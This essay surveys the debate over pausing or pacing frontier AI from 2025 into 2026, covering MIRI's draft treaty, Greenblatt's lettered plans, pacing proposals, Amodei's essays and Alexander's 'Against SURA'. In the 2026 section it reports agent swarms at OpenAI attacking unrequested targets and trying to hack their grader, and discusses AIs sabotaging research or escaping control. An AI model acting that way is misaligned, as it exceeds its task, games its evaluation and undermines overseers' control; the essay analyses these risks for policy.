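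Bensinger thought this chain of AIs was a gamble on several uncertain assumptions. Even if MacAskill were 90 per cent sure that they all held, he would be accepting a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds. Bensinger also doubted that caution would keep a powerful AI peaceful, because leaving humans in control might be riskier for it than taking over. Humans could, for example, build another AI that threatened it.

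Bensinger then accused MacAskill of more or less asking governments to "sit back and let it happen". Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told him that this was a ridiculous misreading, since MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger admitted he had been too confident in his interpretation, but complained that MacAskill had been cagey and that most readers of the review wouldn't have guessed how much the two sides agreed on.

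MacAskill then set out his position in a comment on Bensinger's reply. He called the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and put his own estimate at the lower end. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combined many technical and political measures, each of which would help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and progress becomes very fast. His best guess was that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gave a much larger explosion a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

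He wasn't sure whether slowing AI down in 2025 would be good, and leaned slightly towards speeding it up. If AI's effects came sooner, he reasoned, the explosion might be more drawn out, a shortage of chips would limit it more, and society would start paying attention earlier. So he wanted to be able to slow down later, at what he considered the most dangerous stage, but thought that slowing down in 2025 might make that stage worse. Pause advocates would say that slowing down is much harder at that stage than before it.

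Another commenter asked how all these small measures could add up to decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. Nobody in the exchange gave a calculation, but MacAskill answered that the authors hadn't shown that current work, even with help from better AIs, was so inadequate that only a worldwide moratorium would make any difference. Ordinary measures are worth a lot if the risk is 10 per cent and they can halve it, but they are almost irrelevant if the risk is 95 per cent and they can only bring it down to 94. How certain people were of catastrophe therefore affected what they were willing to support.

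MacAskill also thought the book's message might do harm. In 2024 he had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety to start giving. The person took AI takeover seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill suspected that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was largely responsible. This is one anecdote, and the link to the article is a guess, but it is a concrete example of the damage that moderates fear from radical demands. MacAskill was "pretty agnostic" about whether the authors' campaign was good for the world overall.

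Piper was more sympathetic to the demand to stop. She doubted that companies would build an AI that had long-term goals and surpassed humans at everything, and expected systems that were superhuman only in some respects. She also thought a ban was unlikely before anyone had proof that superintelligence was possible, close and uncontrollable. But she found it outrageous that private companies were trying to build superintelligence, and didn't see why a democracy should let them. Transformer's *Book Review* likewise treated the book as a warning people needed to hear, though a chore to read.

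### A treaty in draft

In November, MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed version of the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagined a coalition led by the United States and China. They measured the size of a training run by the total number of calculations it uses:

| Training | Rule |
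|---|---|
| A run of up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports it in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| A run above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ | Forbidden |

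The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing power that, by the team's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers couldn't make new general-purpose models of that size.

Nobody would be allowed to keep a group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion calculations a second, so sixteen running at full speed would take about a week to do 10²² calculations and two years to do 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

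That protection would weaken if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10²² would produce a model as good as one that needs 10²⁴ today. So they would also ban research into better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a run across many small sites. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but fear that without such restrictions governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

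To check compliance, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and spies. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the data centres, and operators would have to declare what they were running. The coalition could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. It could also require slow connections between chips, which, with 2025 methods, would let people run existing models but not train large new ones. Officials would interview researchers, and whistleblowers would be entitled to asylum.

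A country that suspected another could ask for a surprise inspection. If the coalition's Executive Council agreed unanimously, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft would have both countries run their own intelligence operations and receive all the coalition's information. The team acknowledges that small secret research projects would still be hard to detect.

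An accused country would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up its hardware, or call for sanctions. In an emergency, or if these measures failed, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop when the threat was gone, and not keep any territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would also apply to countries that never joined or that left. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters.

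Since a superpower that broke the treaty could veto any finding against itself, the treaty would have to rely on the United States and China deterring each other. It might still work, because each would know that the other was watching and might strike. But a mistaken strike would be one of the treaty's main risks, and that risk would be highest between countries with nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues also answered Piper's question about waiting. They argued that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police how people use it as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they didn't think existing models could greatly speed up AI research by themselves. They warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved and chips spread. This is a good reason to prepare early,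 but it also means the draft could quickly go out of date.

The halt might last for decades. It could end once alignment researchers had demonstrated success for years and experts agreed that their methods worked. The team conceded that no government had the political will for any of this, and proposed starting with smaller steps to build trust. They estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

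MacAskill had written that someone could believe in a 10 per cent chance of ruin and still think that only a worldwide moratorium would help, but that he knew nobody who did. The draft includes an argument for this position, though its authors are more pessimistic about alignment. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments strictly control much smaller risks. With this argument they don't need to prove that everyone will die, but they still need to show that a halt would reduce the risk by more than MacAskill's collection of smaller measures. Their case for that still depends on alignment being very hard.

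### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote on LessWrong in October that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. His post followed the release of the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban with no time limit.

As Tegmark described the two camps, Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that competition or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, take power away from people or kill everyone. Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding safety standards, like those for medicines, that a developer would have to meet before building a superintelligence. Tegmark expected such rules to leave plenty of room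 for useful AI that people can control.

Tegmark thought the statement was a good test of which camp someone belonged to. He asked the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign it, and none did, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement about extinction risk. He recognised that people might have other reasons for not signing. An employee of one leading company had told him that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career, so Tegmark offered to collect people's promises to sign if enough of their colleagues did.

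Some LessWrong users objected that the division didn't distinguish people who never want a superintelligence from people who want to wait until it is safe. Others replied that both groups want the same thing for now, because neither can get what it wants while companies are racing. PauseAI and Stop AI, for instance, disagree about what should happen after a moratorium, but both want one. A third reply was that some people would prefer to wait until a superintelligence is safe but would rather accept the risk than never build it. They might oppose a ban they expected to become permanent, much as Matthew Barnett had in 2023.

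The division fits people who want a conditional slowdown even less well. MacAskill didn't want to race to superintelligence, but he also didn't want to stop AI development in 2025. Karnofsky had said he would pause the world if he could, while helping companies write the voluntary policies that Tegmark associates with Camp A. Tegmark's question helps show whether someone supports the race as it is, but it is much less useful for learning what they would do if they couldn't stop it.

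An EA Forum user who shared Tegmark's post was dismayed to conclude that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money, power and influence, was in Camp A. The user no longer really identified as an effective altruist for this reason, and asked for counterexamples. Someone replied with poll results.

### What members said they wanted

That August, some people had been accusing rationalists and effective altruists of wanting to speed AI up, and others had been accusing them of wanting to prevent it altogether. The same set of options went up as a poll on each community's main site.

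The LessWrong version, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, listed policies ranging from subsidies for building superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. Readers could agree or disagree with each one separately, and about 30 people voted. These were the main results for the policies that would slow AI down:

| Level of support | Policies |
|---|---|
| Strongest | Pause now, if the whole world does |
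| Strong | Make progress very slow; pause after a major disaster; pause if AI greatly speeds up AI research |
| Moderate | Shut AI down for decades |
| Near zero | Pause now in one country alone; pause if there is mass unemployment; ban AI agents |
| Strong opposition | Never build AGI |

The site subtracts disagreement from agreement, so a score near zero may mean that voters were divided. Voters also seemed to agree with policies they thought were good but insufficient, so strong support for several options doesn't mean that any one of them would have satisfied voters. On personal choices, voters agreed fairly strongly that it was fine to pay for AI and to do safety work, even at a less careful company, but not to invest in AI companies.

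The EA Forum's version, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked people to choose one of 21 positions on a scale. Of the 39 voters, 13 per cent wanted AGI never to be built, 26 per cent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 per cent wanted a pause after a particular event or at a particular threshold. Another 31 per cent preferred other regulation, 5 per cent were neutral, and 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI at a safe American company.

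A second question, about personal choices, received 27 votes. Between 67 and 74 per cent of these voters thought it was acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those would accept work on making AI more capable. Roughly a quarter thought it was wrong to invest in AI.

About 15 of the 39 EA Forum voters (39 per cent) wanted a stop or a pause now, but even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The samples in both polls weren't random, because people chose whether to vote, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. The two polls also can't show whether rationalists are more radical than effective altruists, because one let people support many policies and the other made them pick one.

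The polls count against the claims that hardly anyone in these communities wants a pause and that nearly everyone wants to stop AI forever. Tegmark's division can also leave out many people, since about half the voters on the EA Forum chose either a conditional pause or some other regulation.

The user who had placed most of effective altruism in Camp A wasn't persuaded by the poll. The user wrote that none of the voters represented Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours, and that none was a large donor. This is a fair criticism of using the poll to judge what influential people thought, but it doesn't show that those people wanted to race.

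### Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offered a more useful way to sort these positions in October 2025. He asked what people worried about misaligned AI should do given how much governments and companies are willing to do about it, and labelled the possibilities A to D.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
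| A | Enough governments for a strong international agreement | Developers mostly stop racing and go through the dangerous stage slowly, over perhaps ten years, while spending heavily on safety |
| B | The American government, which makes a longer lead for American companies a top priority | A few years of extra time for safety work |
| C | The leading company, with little help from governments | The company uses a lead of some months to work on alignment |
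| D | A small group of employees at a leading company that doesn't take the risk very seriously | The group does what safety work it can with a small share of the company's computing power |

A person can prefer Plan A and still work full-time on Plan C or D because they don't expect governments to act. To someone in Tegmark's Camp B, that person may look like a supporter of the race. Greenblatt's scheme makes it easier to see that the two may disagree only about what is politically possible. But the scheme takes political will as given, whereas Yudkowsky, Soares and Tegmark were trying to increase it. If people prepare for Plan C because Plan A looks unlikely, fewer will be working to build political support for Plan A.

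Greenblatt's Plan A also differs from MIRI's treaty in that it would let developers continue slowly towards more powerful AI under supervision, while MIRI wants to stop them well before that, possibly for decades. On LessWrong, supporters of Plan A tended to think that a reasonably serious, careful effort would probably succeed. Sceptics thought people kept failing to understand the hardest parts of alignment, and so expected it to go badly. One participant suggested that the disagreement was about how much each extra year would improve the chance of success. Plan A looks excellent if ten careful years would raise that chance from 50 to 90 per cent, but a long halt looks much better if they would raise it only from 5 to 10.

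People still used the letters in 2026, with some changes. "Plan A" became the name of a specific proposal, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, described as the positive vision of the *AI 2027* team, with Greenblatt among those involved. People also used it loosely that year for any agreed global pause, which leaves out the slow, supervised development that Greenblatt had in mind. "Plan C" changed less. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes work by Greenblatt and a co-author, uses it for a situation in which a responsible frontier company must decide what to focus on.

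## 2026: laboratory staff and company heads call for slowing down

On 21 July 2026 the public learned that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. People call this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company where developers share AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating their performance.

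Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worried about a future swarm that was no better aligned and much more capable. He thought that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also didn't think other companies could treat this as OpenAI's problem, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

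Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that AI would probably misbehave in visible ways before it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that researchers could learn from this. The incident fits his prediction. But by the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies doubted that they would have enough time to learn from such incidents.

### From the staff letter to Amodei's essay

A week later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international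 effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) covered it on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and the head of AI safety at Google. This was a big change from 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign the six-month letter.

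But the signatories were also asking for much less. They wanted governments to create a way to slow AI development, and left open whether anyone should use it. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, which overstates their joint request. Some signatories did personally want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

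Staff take much less risk by signing a mild statement alongside their bosses than by signing a call for a ban. One employee had told Max Tegmark he was afraid to sign such a call. The long list of names therefore doesn't show how many staff would support a halt.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, wanted more than a slowdown. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts spread widely, and critics later alleged that the resignation was staged.

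In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) was unimpressed by Coxon, who had apparently spent only a few months at Anthropic and whose interviews didn't make clear how much he knew about its inner workings. That is a fair reason not to treat him as a source of secret information. However, Evan Hubinger, who was staying at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

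Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's announcement. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the July incident. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. He worried that AI was getting better at this and that, mainly as a result, it had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

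Amodei proposed that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, which he said would partly need government support for legal reasons. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

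Amodei still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. He compared studying alignment on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Because newer models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, he thought researchers could now make good use of extra time. The alignment researchers Scott Alexander consulted in 2023 would have disagreed about the earlier models, since they told him they had plenty to do with GPT-4. But Amodei's argument answers Nora Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers stuck with models too weak to learn from.

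Other company heads reacted quickly. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks and would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Five days after the essay, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither man had defended the idea since President Trump rejected it. Neither had given up much by supporting it, although Altman had at least promised to do something that people could check.

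Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's plan, however, relied on governments for most of the slowing down. Anthropic could start only the inspections by itself, and these would slow development only if somebody acted on the findings.

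### What "pacing" would involve

A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing means choosing its speed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares pacing to flattening a curve, with society adjusting the speed of AI progress to what its institutions can handle. Leicht considers a pause a blunder, because development might resume later in worse circumstances, and finds pacing more promising. He also says that no one knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters claim benefits it might not have and opponents attack things nobody has proposed.

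The most detailed attempts to define pacing come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. They count a pause as one way to do this, and suggest that the American government begin by pausing improvements to frontier models until it has rules under which training can resume. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

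The main proposals work in three different ways.

Under a waiting period, a company that finishes training a more capable model would have to wait a set time before using it for research into making later models more capable. Until then, the company would rely on older models and people for that research. This would slow the loop in which each AI speeds up work on the next, and give researchers time to discover whether the new model is trustworthy before it can influence its successor. Lifland and colleagues worry in particular about an AI that sabotages research or trains the next model to share its goals. They suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

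Somebody has to decide which work counts as capabilities research. If an engineer uses the new model to speed up slow software, and that software later trains another model, the engineer may have broken the rule without meaning to.

**Caps on research computing.** Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose limiting the share of its chips that a company can use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean 2026), they describe a company that logs and classifies every job its chips run, then publishes the totals for an independent auditor to verify. At first, the company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. Under the cap, it uses 19 per cent for capabilities research and 51 per cent for customers, and more than doubles the amount for safety research and for detecting misuse.

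They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Such a cap gains a limited amount of time because total computing power keeps growing. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 64 to 15 per cent, and its total computing power quadruples every year. A little over a year later, 15 per cent of the new total equals 64 per cent of the old one. From then on, its research computing keeps growing as fast as it would have without the cap, about a year behind. To slow the growth itself, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage.

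An auditor can check compliance with a cap by counting chips and hours, without judging how dangerous a model is. Larsen and Dean admit, though, that they can't precisely define capabilities research. They also don't expect that a year will be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

**Approval based on evidence of safety.** A company must present an argument, called a safety case, that its model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must stop until it addresses their concerns. This is close to what Hubinger hoped responsible scaling policies would become, with someone other than the company making the decision.

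In August, Lifland and colleagues called a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, their best guess at the ideal system. It would let developers go ahead when they had good evidence of safety, and would reward them for choosing safer methods, even less efficient ones. As an example, they gave a rule that companies must create less than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. At that limit, the risk would add up to about 11 per cent over a year, which is more than many people would accept. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10 per cent" was for a whole decade.

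Alek Westover, writing for the same group three months later, argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026) that this was the wrong system to start with. He said nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under great pressure to let progress continue, and he expected them to end up approving dangerous projects. Matthew Barnett had started from the same difficulty in 2023 but predicted that regulators would never be satisfied and the pause would never end. Westover lists an overlong pause as a smaller concern.

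He also thought that blocking dangerous releases would come too late. In his view, people should find out how well they can slow AI development before the danger is close. Spies could also steal a poorly secured company's methods even if it never released the finished model. He preferred rules that would start slowing companies immediately, such as a six-month waiting period.

The two posts may be compatible, since a system can work badly until people know how to measure risk and be ideal after that. But adopting waiting periods and caps now would slow safe work along with dangerous work. Westover accepts this because he thinks the July incident and the companies' security failures already show that going at full speed is unsafe.

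### Anthropic's delays and how much time they would gain

On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

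Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, much as Hubinger had suggested in 2023. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. A model used only internally can still escape or speed up work on its successor, which is why waiting periods and computing caps apply inside the company.

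Six days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which outlined a law requiring companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This last rule is a legally binding conditional pause, although Amodei dislikes pauses.

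Amodei didn't want compliance with the new law to protect companies from being sued, and he thought American states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. These positions are some evidence against the suspicion that Amodei wanted a weak federal law to shield his company from stronger ones.

Meanwhile, Anthropic took some steps alone. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for capabilities research. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and that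 no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction and used the group's forecasting model to estimate what the waiting periods would achieve:

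| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as in Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians, with a wide range of possible results around each. For the longer period, Lifland "generously" assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps. The estimate for the 14-day period assumes that the rule stays in force the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

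A wait of two or three months can cause a five-month delay because it applies again to every new model. In a much simpler example than Lifland's, every model takes the same amount of work, which people without AI help would need four months to do. Each model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The next table shows when each model would be ready with and without a two-month wait.

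| Model | Without a wait | With a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |
| Second | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 7.5 | Month 10 | 2.5 months |
| Fifth | Month 7.75 | Month 11 | 3.25 months |

The second model is only one month late because researchers keep working at their old speed during the wait. Later models are delayed more, because without the rule each would have arrived very soon after the one before. This is also when a waiting period may matter most for safety. In the example, four new models would otherwise appear in less than four months, leaving researchers hardly any time to examine one before the next arrived.

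Delaying a single pretraining run does much less. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated this. He assumed that Anthropic would continue its other research, so by January its researchers would have better methods for the postponed run and would recover most of the lost time.

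Amodei had called the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with a company's lead, while Lifland was considering when somebody would build a dangerous AI, which six weeks might not change much. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for other reasons.

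The estimates come from a group that wants much larger delays, and nobody can test them yet. They also measure only time, and six weeks spent on preventing theft could be worth far more than two or three days of delay if it stopped someone from stealing the model. Lifland also considered the 14-day wait useful practice. Larsen had also helped write the computing-cap proposal, and the group's preference for caps rests partly on the same kind of forecasting, so the year it expects from a cap deserves the same caution.

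### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei was about whether to stop. Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed it could be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He thought people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

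The AI Futures Project wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain some time and show China that the Americans were serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would let development resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless.

The group had set out its preferred agreement on 9 July, before that month's incident became public. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI 2040* as a story about what governments should do, and stress that it isn't a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world builds superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

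Under this agreement, called Plan A, all research into improving AI becomes public, so governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they move slowly towards superintelligence together. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its AI computers. The name is adapted from nuclear deterrence.

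The openness is also meant to prevent a few people from seizing power. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that even if a company succeeded in aligning a superintelligence, a tiny group of people, or one person, would control the only such systems for some months and could use them to take over the world. A company with a large lead and good safety methods would reduce the danger of misaligned AI but increase the danger of a takeover by the people who control it. This is a reason not to rely on the most careful developer, even if alignment isn't especially hard.

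*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four alternatives, two of which matter for the reply to Amodei:

- **Plan S** is the worldwide halt in the treaty that MIRI's technical governance team drafted in 2025. Lifland would accept either this or Plan A as the result of negotiations.
- **Plan B** is for a world in which negotiations fail. The United States continues as slowly as it can without losing to China, and tries to slow China down, if necessary by sabotage, so that it has more time to spend on safety.

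Lifland went further than Amodei mainly because he expected alignment to take many more years. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland didn't believe that a year or two would be enough for people to know, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping to do the research. This is largely the old disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, although the AI Futures Project is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

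Even Amodei's shorter timetable would be difficult without China's cooperation. He estimated that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown of one or two years would use up that lead. He wanted to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and his September plan included seeking Chinese cooperation. But Lifland noted that the second essay mentioned international coordination only sparingly, as if an American slowdown could make the risk very small by itself. On Amodei's figures, an American slowdown could do that only if the chip controls worked very well or alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

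The AI Futures Project also had a newer answer to the objection that a country which stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Chinese companies learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, and they may steal American methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. Westover therefore thought the American lead was larger than it looked. This means the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing alone than people assumed in 2023, but the effect would weaken as Chinese companies approached the frontier and had to make more of their own discoveries.

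Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objected to the strategy behind Amodei's proposals. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which good practices help Anthropic attract employees and customers, so competitors copy them. He says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them, and that those companies usually become more interested in it. He admits that this strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thought the race to the top did not justify also racing on capabilities when the best practices on offer were still "woefully inadequate", and noted that Amodei himself accepted that a company could set an example from second place.

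Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible is hard to assess, because no American government has seriously tried to negotiate one. Lifland's plan would test the claim, and it includes Plan B in case the attempt fails. But the plan lacks a clear point at which to give up. A government that had paused would have to judge whether Chinese leaders were determined to race or only bargaining, while its lead of perhaps six to 12 months shrank. It would lose the chance of an agreement if it gave up too soon, but waiting too long would leave less of the lead to use for safety work under Plan B.

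## October to December 2026: should companies and their staff stop on their own?

While Amodei and the AI Futures Project argued about what governments should require, rationalists argued about what worried companies and employees should do on their own. Scott Alexander thought too many people had decided that the only decent answer was to stop immediately and warn the public. He called this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argued against it in a long LessWrong post on 31 October. People were still replying to the post in December.

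### Plan C and the case against SURA

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) merged the AI Futures Project's lettered plans into two. His Plan A is any route to a global pause, hopefully one lasting decades. People would spend the time on alignment, making humans more intelligent, or strengthening the pause so it could last indefinitely. Plan A covers both the slow, supervised development in *AI 2040* and the halt in MIRI's draft treaty.

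His Plan C is for a world in which nobody wins a global pause and the companies keep racing. It would go roughly like this:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously, which Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They "burn the lead", meaning that they spend their advantage over the nearest careless rival on alignment research, using their very advanced AIs.
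4. Just before that rival catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

One company six months ahead of everyone else would have six months for this research, while two companies with a joint lead of two months would have two months. The plan resembles the "surgical" pause that Alexander described in 2023. He called it dangerous, but found it hard to think of anything better if no global pause came in time.

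Alexander wanted people to work as hard as they could for Plan A, where he thought the chances of survival were highest, and to keep Plan C ready in case they failed. He considered this the natural strategy and said it always had been. By his account, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely until about 2023, so they prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT made the public pay attention to AI, they put more work into Plan A. He thought they were right to do so but had now gone too far. He said newcomers had either never heard that Plan C was an option or took it for an accelerationist trick, while veterans scorned it as though someone had refuted it long ago.

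He defined SURA as the belief that stopping alone and raising awareness is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to its supporters:

- A company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
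- Its worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries, such as China, to carry on.

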